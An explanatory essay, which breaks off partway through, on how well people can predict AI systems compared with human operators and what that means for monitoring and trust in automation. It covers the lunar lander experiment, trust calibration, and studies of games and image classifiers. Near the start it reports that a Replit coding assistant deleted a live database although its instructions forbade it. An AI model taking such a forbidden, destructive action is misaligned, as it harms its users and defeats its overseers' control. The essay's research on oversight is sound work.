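# How predictable AI systems are compared with people, and what that means for monitoring them

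## What predicting an AI system means

A person who supervises an AI system often has to make a decision while the system is still working. Suppose a company has set an agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools) to tidy up a customer database. Halfway through, the agent has merged some duplicate records, left others alone and opened a table that nobody mentioned. To decide whether to stop it, the supervisor has to predict what it will do next. Stopping a run that would have ended well wastes the work, but letting a bad one continue can do far more harm. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

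People supervise other people as well as AI systems, and they have a lifetime's practice at guessing when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Finding out whether they can do this as well with an AI system requires experiments. The answer depends partly on what counts as predicting, and researchers use the word in more than one way.

### Who predicts, from what, and what

For supervision, predictability means how well a particular predictor, with particular information, can predict a particular feature of a system's behaviour. A claim about predictability is hard to check unless it specifies the predictor, the information and the feature. For example, "this model is unpredictable" might mean that a user cannot guess its next sentence, or that its developers cannot forecast how often it will fail next month, and either could be true without the other.

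The predictor may be a person, the AI system itself or a second computer model. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out predictability as its own research field, discusses all three. People form expectations from experience, many systems can attach a confidence score to their answers, and engineers can train a separate model on a system's past successes and failures. Rabanser and colleagues list predictability among the dimensions of a reliable agent, and they are referring to the system's self-assessment: "Can the system recognize when it is likely to fail?" An agent could do well on that test and still surprise the people watching it, for instance if its confidence is never shown to them.

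*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also gives a formal definition, which makes the dependence on the predictor explicit. In its simplest version, the unpredictability of a system is

Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

where the minimum runs over all predictors p̂ in some family F_b. Here i is the task, s the system and u the user. V is whatever the predictor has to foresee, such as success, and v is what happened. S scores the forecast. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25. The b stands for a budget: the data, time and computing power that the predictor may use. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting the scores of language models, adopts the same definition and counts information as part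 of the constraint, so that a predictor may have to work without seeing the model's output. Note that Q is the error of the best predictor in the family. An actual supervisor may do a good deal worse.

The Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents attempted navigation tasks, gives an idea of how much the forecaster's information matters. Burnell and colleagues tried to predict whether an agent would succeed at each task, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports the Brier scores, where lower is better, for several methods applied to the same agents. Always predicting the more common result scored 0.453. Using the overall success rate as the forecast scored 0.248, barely better than always predicting 50 per cent. Using each agent's own success rate scored 0.176, and a model that also used the size, distance and position of the reward scored 0.154.

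Outcome prediction is foreseeing whether the system will succeed or fail, and action prediction is foreseeing which action it will take next. A supervisor may also want to know how the system will behave in a setting where nobody has yet seen it work. The same paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. One system's results depend on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and two others' on both. The results of the remaining two follow no simple pattern in either factor. A passenger in the first car can look at a map and decline the trips it is likely to handle badly, while a passenger in either of the last two has little more than the average to predict from. But the first passenger learned the pattern from trips the car has already made, and that knowledge may not help when the car first drives in snow.

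### Moves and results

Observers can sometimes predict the outcome an AI system will reach without predicting the actions it will take. The usual example is a chess program. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves without a computer's help could play those moves and be just as strong. Its programmers were not that strong, so they could not have predicted each move, but they could be fairly confident that it would beat almost anyone. The entry is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who ran into the same limit when he tried to write a character with an amplified mind. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as a chess program improves, observers become more certain of the result and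 less certain of the next move.

In a thought experiment from the first of these entries, an observer assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make. A second player, RandomBlue, then draws its moves at random from those same probabilities. On every turn the observer is as unsure about one player's move as about the other's, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably better than the observer had found, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

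The database agent's supervisor cannot tell from the action alone whether the unexplained table is the start of a disaster or a sensible check that the supervisor had not thought of. Their interpretation depends on how competent they already believe the agent to be at this kind of task.

The chess example shows that outcomes can be easier to predict than actions, but it gives no reason to think they usually are. Arbital itself makes an exception for very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best play. Noughts and crosses is an example. A more important limit for monitoring is that Deep Blue's wins were easy to foresee because it was so much stronger than most opponents. If a system succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, people can't tell which 40 will fail just from knowing that it aims to succeed.

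A system's actions can also be easy to predict when its mistakes are not. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a classifier that gives every input the same label. If a spam filter passes every message as genuine, its next action is easy to predict, but predicting its next mistake requires recognising spam, which was the original problem. A supervisor may need to predict both actions and mistakes, since an agent can complete its task successfully and destroy something valuable on the way.

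### Determinism, randomness and explanation

A deterministic system always behaves the same way from the same starting conditions, but people may still be unable to predict it. Under the formal definition, its unpredictability is zero if the family contains every computable function, which describes a predictor with no limits, and people do have limits. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives an example with quite simple physics. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After twelve bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 240 million, and an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks. Similarly, a grandmaster would not foresee every move of a deterministic chess program, although a second copy of the program would.

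Randomness, for its part, leaves some things easy to predict. Take an agent that succeeds with a probability of 0.7 on every task, like a biased coin. The best possible forecast is "70 per cent" each time, and its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which no amount of study will improve. Over a thousand independent runs a manager can nevertheless count on about 700 successes, give or take thirty. That is enough to set a budget for repairs and useless for deciding when to intervene. A second agent might also succeed 70 per cent of the time but fail only on tasks that involve, say, foreign currencies, and there a supervisor who knew the pattern could step in every time. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, accuracy alone cannot tell these two agents apart. (Whether a system does the same thing when it gets the same task again is a separate property, consistency.)

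Predictability also differs from explainability, which concerns why a system did what it did. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, define predictability as a person's ability to foresee an AI's output, and note that people can base a forecast on past accuracy without understanding how the system arrives at its results. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes the two by timing. When a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, an explanation accounts for the failure afterwards, but the sender wanted to know beforehand. A good explanation doesn't guarantee a good forecast, even for software as easy to explain as the spam filter that labels every message genuine. A language model can also produce a humanlike explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

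*Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* sets out Sheridan's list of the properties that make automation trustworthy, which has separate entries for statistical reliability, understandability, and the automation telling its user what it will do next. Understanding is probably most useful in new settings. A track record covers conditions like those in which the system earned it, so in other conditions a supervisor needs some idea of how the system works to judge whether the record still applies.

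### A human as the yardstick

If an experiment finds that people foresee an AI's failures 60 per cent of the time, the figure is hard to interpret on its own. The task may be one where nobody could do better, or the system may fail in ways that people find strange. Kandul and colleagues observe that researchers have no shared idea of how much predictability is sufficient, and they propose human predictability as a "natural benchmark". The same observers, with the same view of the task, predict a human operator and an AI, and the difference between the observers' two scores is the predictability gap. In a simulated moon-landing game, the AI was harder to predict than the human operators.

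The proposal to compare an AI system's predictability with a human operator's makes a good deal of sense. Organisations already ask people to oversee other people, and have built their procedures around how well that works. If an AI is harder to predict than the operator it replaces, there is reason to doubt that those procedures will be adequate. The comparison also partly controls for the difficulty of the task, which affects both scores.

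But the benchmark measures how hard an AI system is to predict relative to a person. People might predict a human operator's errors so badly that predicting an AI's errors equally well would not be reassuring. Kandul and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which observers who recognise good runs but miss bad ones could score equally on both operators and still be poor supervisors. The result will also depend on which human is used for comparison, since a nervous beginner and a veteran presumably fail in different ways.

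The rate of failure also matters. If a human operator fails in ten runs out of a hundred and the supervisor foresees seven of those failures, three are missed. If an AI fails in four runs out of a hundred and the supervisor foresees two, only two are missed. The AI is less predictable but the overall result is better, which is why Kandul and colleagues want any gain in performance weighed against the loss in predictability. A gap in predictability is a reason to examine oversight more closely, but whether that oversight is adequate depends on the number of missed failures and the harm each one does.

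### Cockpits, control rooms and trust

People worried about machines surprising their operators long before language models existed. When airlines introduced automated flight control, Earl Wiener observed pilots in the cockpit wanting to know "what's it doing now?", why it was doing that and what it would do next. Human-factors researchers came to use the term "automation surprise" for cases where the automation commands something other than what the crew expects. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, which draws on a series of investigations of pilots, treats these surprises as breakdowns in coordination between crew and machine that share a common pattern, though they might look like separate glitches. Its researchers found the same pattern among physicians who used computer systems in critical care. Aviation rules require flight-critical software to run deterministically,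 so randomness is a poor explanation for the pilots' surprises. Their displays could leave out information they needed about the state of the aircraft, and they sometimes misunderstood how the automation worked.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already described the supervisor's position in industrial plants. Automation leaves the operator with the jobs the designer could not automate, chiefly monitoring and taking over. Monitoring means watching a system at work to notice a failure, or the approach of one, in time to act. The irony is that engineers install the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. If human judgement was not good enough to make a decision, the operator has no clear basis for rejecting the computer's. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and the same problem arose with Deep Blue fourteen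 years later. An operator who must check the details needs a computer that decides by methods and at a pace a person can follow, even where this is less efficient and gives up part of the machine's advantage.

Theories of trust in automation grew out of the same difficulty, since an operator who cannot follow every decision has to rely on something else. Muir adapted Rempel and colleagues' account of trust in close relationships, in which trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, trace how this sequence came to be used in models of operators and machines. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, describe the first stage as building a mental model that lets the operator understand and predict the system.

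Muir and Moray tested the sequence on a simulated process-control task and found little support for it. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, according to *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a later re-examination, notes that the results suggested the opposite order of stages. Predictability may well contribute to trust, but the evidence that trust starts with it is weak.

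Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat predictability as one of several bases for trust. An operator may trust automation for its performance (what it does, including how reliable and predictable it is), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers built it). They define trust as an attitude, roughly a person's expectation that another person or a machine will help them reach their goals when the result is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or accepting what it produces. Trust and reliance usually occur together, but an operator who trusts the automation may not have time to switch it on.

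People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, and they add that trust should ideally follow changes in capability across functions and over time. For a supervisor deciding case by case whether to intervene, trust calibration is therefore the match between how much they rely on the system and how reliable it is in that case. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that checking this match takes independent evidence of the system's performance. Asking users whether their trust feels about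 right measures something else.

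## Testing whether people predict an AI as well as a human

Kandul and colleagues ran their moon-landing experiment at ETH Zurich in June 2022, with 119 students from local universities. In the game, lunar lander, the player fires a spaceship's main and side engines to land it between two flags before time runs out. The rules are simple, but landing is hard because the player has to control the ship's speed and rotation at the same time. The researchers wanted a game that few of the students had seen before, so that everyone would start the predictions with about the same exposure to it.

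### The lunar lander experiment

Each student saw a few examples of successful and failed landings and then played 30 rounds, with feedback after each. Most never landed the ship, and the average success rate was 10.5 per cent.

The students then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped at a random point between 50 and 75 per cent of the way through the flight, and the student guessed whether the ship would land safely. The researchers picked one landing at random from each set of 20 and paid the student eight Swiss francs if the guess for that landing was correct. Students got no feedback on their guesses. For some of them, the screen always showed whether an AI or a human was flying. The others weren't told, so the researchers could check whether the label "AI" affected people's predictions. At the end, the students estimated how many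 landings in each set they had predicted correctly, and earned a further two francs for an estimate within one of the true number.

The AI was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It began by acting at random and improved over many games, with no guidance on how to land. Its method was odd by human standards. It tended to fly outside the area marked by the flags and then slide the ship along the ground into the space between them. People more often try to steady the ship over the centre of the screen and then lower it.

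An AI trained on this game is normally much better at it than a person. Kandul and colleagues adapted the game so that the AI did only as well as the human operator, and the recordings of both had the same success rate. Without this change, the AI might have landed 19 times out of 20 and the human 10. A student who said "success" every time would then have scored 95 per cent on the AI and 50 per cent on the human. The AI would have looked much more predictable, even though the student could not tell which flights were going wrong.

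### What the students predicted

The students predicted the human better than the AI, both when the ship landed and when it crashed or ran out of time. When they knew who was flying, they correctly predicted 61.6 per cent of the AI's successes and 69.8 per cent of the human's. For failures, the figures were 54.2 per cent for the AI and 65.9 per cent for the human.

The results were similar for students who didn't know which operator was the AI. They correctly predicted 58.6 per cent of the AI's successes against 65.6 per cent of the human's, and 57.5 per cent of the AI's failures against 66.2 per cent of the human's. All four differences between AI and human were significant at the 1 per cent level. Since these students also predicted the AI less well, prejudice about AI is unlikely to be the cause.

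In a regression on both groups together, the human operator's estimated advantage was 9 percentage points (standard error 1). The student's own skill at the game had no significant effect, although the better players expected to score higher. The estimated difference between a student who never landed and one who always did was 1 point (standard error 3).

That null result is poor evidence about what an expert pilot could foresee, because the students were novices with 30 rounds of practice. The regression also estimates a single skill effect across both operators. If skill helped only in predicting the human's flights, the estimate would understate that benefit because it averages over the AI's flights too.

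### Why 58.6 per cent can be worse than guessing

Kandul and colleagues compared their students' predictions with a coin toss, and the students were more accurate for both operators. But as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote, guessing "success" every time would have been right 60 per cent of the time, because that was the share of recorded landings that succeeded.

The students' overall accuracy follows from the figures for successes and failures, weighted by how common each was. With the operator named, it comes to

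AI: 0.6 × 61.6 + 0.4 × 54.2 = 58.6 per cent

H: 0.6 × 69.8 + 0.4 × 65.9 = 68.2 per cent

In a set of 20 landings by the AI, the students predicted 11.7 correctly on average, slightly fewer than the 12 they would have got right by guessing "success" every time. For the human's landings, they averaged 13.6. None of the students guessed "success" every time, and they had little reason to. Without feedback they could not learn that most of the recorded landings succeeded, and about nine in ten of their own attempts had failed.

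The students could still tell good flights from bad ones to some extent with both operators. Balanced accuracy is a better measure of this ability. It averages the share of successes and the share of failures that an observer calls correctly. Someone who always says "success" gets every success and no failures, so they score 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss. The students scored 57.9 per cent for the AI and 67.9 per cent for the human.

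| | Successes called correctly (%) | Failures called correctly (%) | Overall accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, operator named | 61.6 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 57.9 |
| Human, operator named | 69.8 | 65.9 | 68.2 | 67.9 |
| AI, operator hidden | 58.6 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| Human, operator hidden | 65.6 | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| Always guessing "success" | 100 | 0 | 60 | 50 |

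The difference between plain accuracy and balanced accuracy grows as failures become rarer. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using balanced accuracy to choose between automated judges, which are models that check other models' answers for problems such as safety violations. In one of its cases, 8.3 per cent of the answers were violations. Judge A caught 76 per cent of the violations and correctly cleared 85 per cent of the acceptable answers. Judge B caught 57 per cent and cleared 92 per cent. Judge B has the higher plain accuracy, at 90 per cent to Judge A's 85, but a judge that cleared every answer would score about 92. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, at 81 per cent to Judge B's 75.

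The same paper uses a related measure, Youden's J, which is easy to apply to the lunar lander results. When the operator was named, students predicted success for 61.6 per cent of the AI flights that succeeded and 45.8 per cent of those that failed. J is the difference, 15.8 points. For the human operator, the figures were 69.8 and 34.1 per cent, a difference of 35.7 points. By this measure, the students were more than twice as good at telling the human's successes from the human's failures. The 9-point gap in accuracy understates the difference because random guessing would already give 50 per cent accuracy on average.

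The students guessed "success" for about 55 per cent of the AI's flights and 56 per cent of the human's, so they were about equally optimistic about both. Their predictions were less accurate for the AI because they were worse at picking out which of its flights would fail. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) published each guess with the actual result in *AI_human_predictability*, so other researchers can repeat this calculation for individual students.

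Balanced accuracy also has limits. People's guesses probably depend on how common failures are, even though the formula does not. If the researchers had announced that 95 per cent of landings succeed, most students would presumably have guessed "success" more often, and so predicted more of the successes correctly and fewer of the failures. The measure also gives equal weight to accuracy on successes and on failures, though a supervisor may care much more about failures.

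### An unfamiliar strategy, or something about AI

The results are good evidence that these students found this AI harder to predict than this human operator. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems in general are harder to predict than people.

Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), describe the problem in experiments on people. If a researcher uses one man and one woman to study how people respond to men and women, any difference may come from those two individuals. Wells and Windschitl argue that such an experiment has an effective sample size of one, however many participants take part. One of their examples is research on whether jurors find children less credible than adults as witnesses. Children seemed less credible in some experiments, more credible in others, and equally credible in the rest, but most of the experiments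 had used only one child and one adult. When Wells and two colleagues tested 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults giving evidence, credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

AI systems may vary at least as much. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) divided 1,250 people among 25 algorithms that rank political posts on social media, about 50 to each. Participants studied a feed sorted by their algorithm, then practised, with feedback, predicting which of two new posts it would rank higher. In a final test without feedback, their accuracy averaged 85 per cent for five of the algorithms and 54 per cent for the other twenty. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy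 was about 80 per cent or higher for each of the five, and about 62 per cent or lower for each of the others. A researcher who tested only one algorithm could have concluded that people predict AI very well or hardly at all, depending on the algorithm.

Popowski and colleagues had sorted the algorithms in advance, expecting an algorithm to be predictable if its rule comes readily to mind, forms a single idea, and gives the same results as a person applying that idea. Software complexity was not a criterion, and two of the five predictable algorithms used a language model to rate how factual or how well written a post was. People were bad at predicting an algorithm that ranked posts by the proportion of commas in their punctuation, a rule that is easy to compute but that almost nobody would think of. The study had no human benchmark, and some of the algorithms were quite contrived, so it can't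 show whether a person sorting the posts would have been easier to predict.

Like the comma rule, the AI's landing method is easy to describe, but it might not occur to a student who had just spent 30 rounds trying to land from above. When the ship drifted outside the flags, that student would probably think the pilot was in trouble, but this AI normally began its landings that way.

Practice may also have helped more directly with the human's flights. *Joint Action*, a review of how people coordinate with one another, describes the theory that we predict other people's movements using our own experience of making them. Ikegami and Ganesh (2017), in *Shared Mechanisms in the Estimation of Self-Generated Actions*, found some support for this among darts experts. They showed 16 experts videos of a beginner's throws, hid the dart's flight, and asked which of 11 zones of the board it had hit.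 The experts were told the right answer after each throw, and their predictions improved. But as they improved, their own throws drifted away from the centre of the board, which did not happen when they learned to predict a beginner at bowling. This suggests that predicting a throw and making one use some of the same mental processes.

If the theory applies to a spaceship steered from a keyboard, the students' own practice would have helped them predict only the human operator. The study found no effect of skill, which counts against this a little, since better players should have gained more from their practice. But perhaps trying to land the way a human does is enough to help, even for players who often crash.

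Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to the different landing patterns, and they suspect that AI systems often solve problems in ways people would not. That seems plausible for systems that learn by trial and error without human examples. But their evidence is indirect, because the design rules out the label and the success rate as explanations but never varies the landing pattern separately from the operator. How to close the gap also depends on the explanation. An hour of watching the slide might close much of it if students are just unfamiliar with that pattern, but practice won't help if the AI's failures give no visible warning until the last second.

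### Choices in designing a new test

To separate the effect of strategy from that of the operator, researchers could train a second AI to descend from above and teach a human pilot to slide in from the side, then ask observers to predict all four pilots. If both sliding pilots turned out to be hard to predict, the strategy would be the likely cause. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, while testing software that predicts behaviour. They programmed agents to follow ten simple scripts, such as patrolling clockwise, in a grid game, and asked ten people to act out the same scripts without seeing the code. Other participants watched 20 steps of play and predicted the next five actions. Because the people and the agents were following roughly the same plan, strategy would be unlikely to explain any gap in how predictable they were. The scores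 are not comparable with those for success-or-failure guesses, though, because players had six possible actions at each step, so random guessing would be right only about one time in six.

A new test should also include several AI agents and several human pilots. Adding more students to the lunar lander experiment would give a more precise estimate for the same two operators, but no information about others. Unlike most of the literature, the methods blog Data Colada is less concerned with the number of examples than with whether they have their effect for the reason the researcher has in mind. It criticises papers that call for dozens or hundreds of examples while paying little attention to how researchers choose them. Two agents that land differently might do more to explain the gap than ten that all slide in from the side.

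Kandul and colleagues matched the skill of the human and AI operators, so a difference in success rates could not by itself make one seem more predictable than the other. But nobody would deploy the weakened AI, and it may fail in ways that the full-strength version never does. The experiment would then measure how well people foresee failures that the researchers introduced. Researchers could instead leave the AI at full strength and show observers equal numbers of its successes and failures. Observers would then judge the AI's real failures, but they would see them far more often than a supervisor would.

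It is hard to choose what proportion of landings should be failures. An even split is convenient because plain and balanced accuracy are then equal. But if a system fails 5 per cent of the time, observers need to watch 160 landings to see eight failures, and their attention may well wander. Kandul and colleagues point out that when failures are rare, supervisors will concentrate on catching them, whereas the students in their study were paid the same for correctly predicting a success as for correctly predicting a failure. Researchers also have to decide whether to tell observers the failure rate. If they don't, two people who read the flights equally well could get different scores because one of them expects more crashes.

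Sports scientists have long used a method called temporal occlusion, in which they stop a video of a serve or a shot at a chosen cutoff and ask viewers what happens next. In *The effects of sport expertise and shot results*, Li and Feng (2020) showed 88 men videos of basketball free throws, each stopped at one of four points. When the video stopped with the ball at the top of its arc, college players and non-athletes were both close to chance. When it stopped as the ball approached the basket, the players were right 71 per cent of the time and the non-athletes 59 per cent. An experiment that used only the earlier cutoff would have found no benefit from expertise.

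In the lunar lander experiment, using the same cutoff for both operators may have made the AI's flights harder to predict. Halfway through a flight, the human's ship may already be steady above the pad, while the AI's is still outside the flags and has yet to begin its slide. If so, part of the gap exists because the students saw less of what mattered in the AI's flights. Testing several fixed cutoffs would show whether the gap shrinks as the AI begins its slide. It would be better to set these in seconds from the start, because the length of a clip cut at 50 per cent of the flight depends on when the flight ends, which can give away the result if crashes tend to come early.

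A test without feedback measures how well people predict an unfamiliar system, which is roughly a supervisor's position on the first day, while a test with feedback measures how predictable the system becomes with experience. In a second experiment by Ikegami and Ganesh, the darts experts' predictions improved significantly less when the researchers gave them no feedback and falsely told them that the beginner was aiming at unknown targets. Because the experiment changed both things at once, it can't isolate the effect of feedback. A reasonable compromise is to let people practice with feedback and then test them without it, as Popowski and colleagues did. People need equal practice with both operators, and the practice will also teach them how often each one fails.

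The last choice is who should make the predictions. Students are easy to recruit, but the people who supervise AI systems at work usually know the task. Experts seem likely to predict better. *Do we agree on who is playing the ball?*, a study of tennis doubles, cites a meta-analysis of sports research that found experts predict actions earlier and more accurately than novices.

The basketball experiments show, however, that scoring only successes can be misleading. Across all four cutoffs, the college players correctly called 69 per cent of the shots that went in, compared with 60 per cent for non-athletes. For misses, the players got 42 per cent and the non-athletes 48. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, was therefore 55.5 per cent for players and 54 per cent for non-athletes. Li and Feng (2021), in *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction*, tested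 another 42 men and found no significant difference in how well players and non-athletes told hits from misses. At the two earliest cutoffs, the players were more inclined to say that the ball would go in. If they had been tested only on successful shots, they would have looked like much better forecasters. An expert supervisor with the same optimism about an AI would miss more of its failures than a novice.

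## Whether the gap appears in other tasks

Students predicted the lunar lander AI less well than the human pilot, but that study covered only one game and one unusual way of landing. Other researchers have asked people to predict an AI's next attack in a strategy game, its choices about money, or the object it would identify in a meaningless picture. Many of these studies didn't compare the AI with people, and those that did found different results. People badly misjudged what a language model would choose in economic games, whereas some very simple programs were probably easier to predict than the people who imitated them.

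### Predicting the next move

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 people at Oregon State University could predict an AI's actions in a game. None had taken a course in AI. The AI had learned to maximize its score by playing 30,000 games. At each of 14 decisions, it had to attack one of four objects on a map, such as a fort or an enemy tank. Participants predicted which object it would attack, then saw what it did. Three of the four groups also got explanations of its decisions: bar charts of its estimated scores, heat maps of what had influenced those estimates, or both.

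Accuracy depended heavily on the situation. At four of the decision points, at least 75 per cent of the participants without explanations were right. At several others, no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. At one of these, 77 per cent were wrong. Many of them expected the AI to attack an enemy tank because it was weak or because it threatened an ally. The AI didn't defend the ally and attacked an enemy elsewhere. One participant who predicted this correctly had noticed that destroying a fort earned more points than destroying a tank.

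Most participants seem to have expected the AI to protect its friends, as a human player might. But the study had no human benchmark, and a human player who cared only about the score could have made the same choice and surprised the same people.

People seem to predict other people's moves quite sensibly, even in games that are new to them. In an experiment in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), participants watched a match and suggested the player's next move. Their suggestions gave the players' actual moves about as much probability as a computer model of a beginner did. If watchers predict by imagining what they would do themselves, they should do well with human beginners and badly with an AI that plays in a way nobody would imagine. The experiment included no AI players, so it can't confirm the prediction about AI.

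Jha and colleagues' grid game gives some evidence in the other direction. Their prediction software generates short programs that could explain a player's moves so far. Predicting several moves ahead, it was right about 52 per cent of the moves of agents that followed simple scripts, and 33 per cent of the moves of people acting out the same scripts. Human observers did about as well as the software with both kinds of player, which suggests that they too found the scripted agents easier to predict. The evidence about the observers is indirect, because the software predicted further ahead than they did, and the lack of a significant difference between two scores doesn't prove that they are equal.

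It makes sense that a program that walks clockwise round a wall is easier to predict than a person trying to do the same, because people lose count or get bored. The observers were better than the software at predicting people who had an obvious goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, but the software did better with some repetitive routines.

### Playing alongside an AI

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players cannot see their own cards and depend on a limited number of hints from their partners. To play well, each player has to work out what a hint means and how the partner will react to the next one. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the best agent at the time that had learned the game for itself averaged 15.8 points with human partners. The best rule-based agent, which programmers had designed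 around human habits of play, averaged 15, but people regarded rule-based agents as better teammates.

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig and colleagues (2026) asked 94 students to play two games each with a human, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. The students then rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that the partner's reactions in different situations were predictable. The human and the rule-based agent both averaged 3.7, and the learned agent averaged 2.3.

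These ratings record how predictable a partner felt, and nobody checked them against actual predictions. The students also learned whether each partner was human or artificial before rating it. That may have affected the comparison with the human, but it can't explain the difference between the two artificial partners.

A bigger problem is that the learned agent may just have been a bad partner. It had trained only with the rule-based agent, and agents trained with a single partner tend to make more mistakes with other players. The students rated it between 2.1 and 2.9 on every questionnaire item, including whether it was dependable and whether it tried to solve problems, so its low predictability score may partly reflect a general dislike of playing with it. By contrast, the two lunar lander pilots had the same success rate.

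Learned partners can also be popular. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu and colleagues tested several Hanabi agents with 241 people. Some of the highest ratings for teamwork went to agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that discourages agents from developing private conventions with their training partners. Players could press a button whenever a partner's last move seemed questionable. Counting these presses should measure surprise better than a questionnaire at the end, although players may also press the button for a move they expected but thought foolish.

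Players of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, have drawn similar distinctions between trained AI partners. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), participants complained that some agents behaved erratically, such as by moving onions around for no apparent reason. They described agents trained with a wider range of simulated partners as logical and deliberate. This training also helped the agents adapt to human partners, so it is hard to tell whether players found them easier to predict or just more helpful.

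### Guessing what a classifier sees

Adversarial images are designed to make an image classifier go wrong. Some look to people like coloured blobs or television static, yet the classifier labels them as a bagel or an armadillo. Researchers had taken such mistakes as a sign that machine vision works quite differently from human vision, which would suggest that people are very bad at predicting them.

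People were fairly good at predicting how an image classifier would mislabel pictures. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed 200 people 48 pictures that AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, had mislabelled. Each picture came with two labels, and participants had to say which one AlexNet had chosen. They were right 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. In a test with a new group, the other label was AlexNet's second choice, so people might have to decide between "bagel" and "pretzel". Even then, 91 per cent of them tended to pick AlexNet's first choice.

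In a harder version, participants chose among all 48 labels, and 88 per cent of them did better than chance. Beating chance took only two correct answers, because random guessing would get one picture right on average. A more useful figure is the 63 per cent of pictures for which the machine's label was among the five most popular human answers. Chance would put this at about 10 per cent.

Zhou and Firestone then asked another group what each picture showed, without asking them to think about a machine. This group agreed with AlexNet about as much as the group trying to predict its answers did. So the people making predictions probably didn't need any insight into how AlexNet worked. They saw a likeness to a bagel, and AlexNet, which had learned from photographs that people had labelled, responded to some of the same features.

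The study had no human benchmark, though it would have been easy to ask people to guess another person's label. Participants also knew that the machine had mistaken the picture for a familiar object, and in an experiment with altered handwritten digits, they had to choose a digit other than the real one. So they were predicting which mistake the classifier had made. A supervisor usually has to predict whether a system will make a mistake at all, and someone could be good at the first task and poor at the second.

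### What people expect in economic games

In an economic game, the money each player earns depends on their own choices and their partner's. Researchers can ask people to predict a partner's choice and then check the prediction against what the partner does. This check matters because many studies report only what people expect of an AI, and people can expect the same thing of an AI and a human but be right about only one of them.

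Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, had people play four games once, each with either a human or an AI partner. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Of those with a human partner, 59 per cent expected cooperation, compared with 52 per cent of those with an AI partner, but the difference was not statistically significant. In two other games, Chicken and Stag Hunt, expectations of human and AI partners differed by no more than three percentage points.

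Participants treated the AI worse than they treated human partners. In a game about trust, the first player could take a risk that paid off only if the second player chose to share the gains. When the first player took the risk, 75 per cent of second players shared with a human and 34 per cent with an AI. People expected much the same from both partners, so this difference in behaviour is not evidence of a predictability gap.

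The forecast of 52 per cent cooperation was also about right, since the AI copied human behaviour and 49 per cent of people cooperated with a human partner in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers had built in this similarity, though, and had told participants that the AI was being developed to reason like a person. The experiment is good evidence that people don't assume an AI will be selfish, but it can't show how well they predict an AI that makes its own choices.

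He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, told 300 people that a chatbot had made a series of decisions about money on behalf of a human user. They showed participants the chatbot's instructions and paid a bonus for each good forecast of its average choice. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. In a later experiment, another 300 people predicted the average choices of other participants, which provides a human benchmark.

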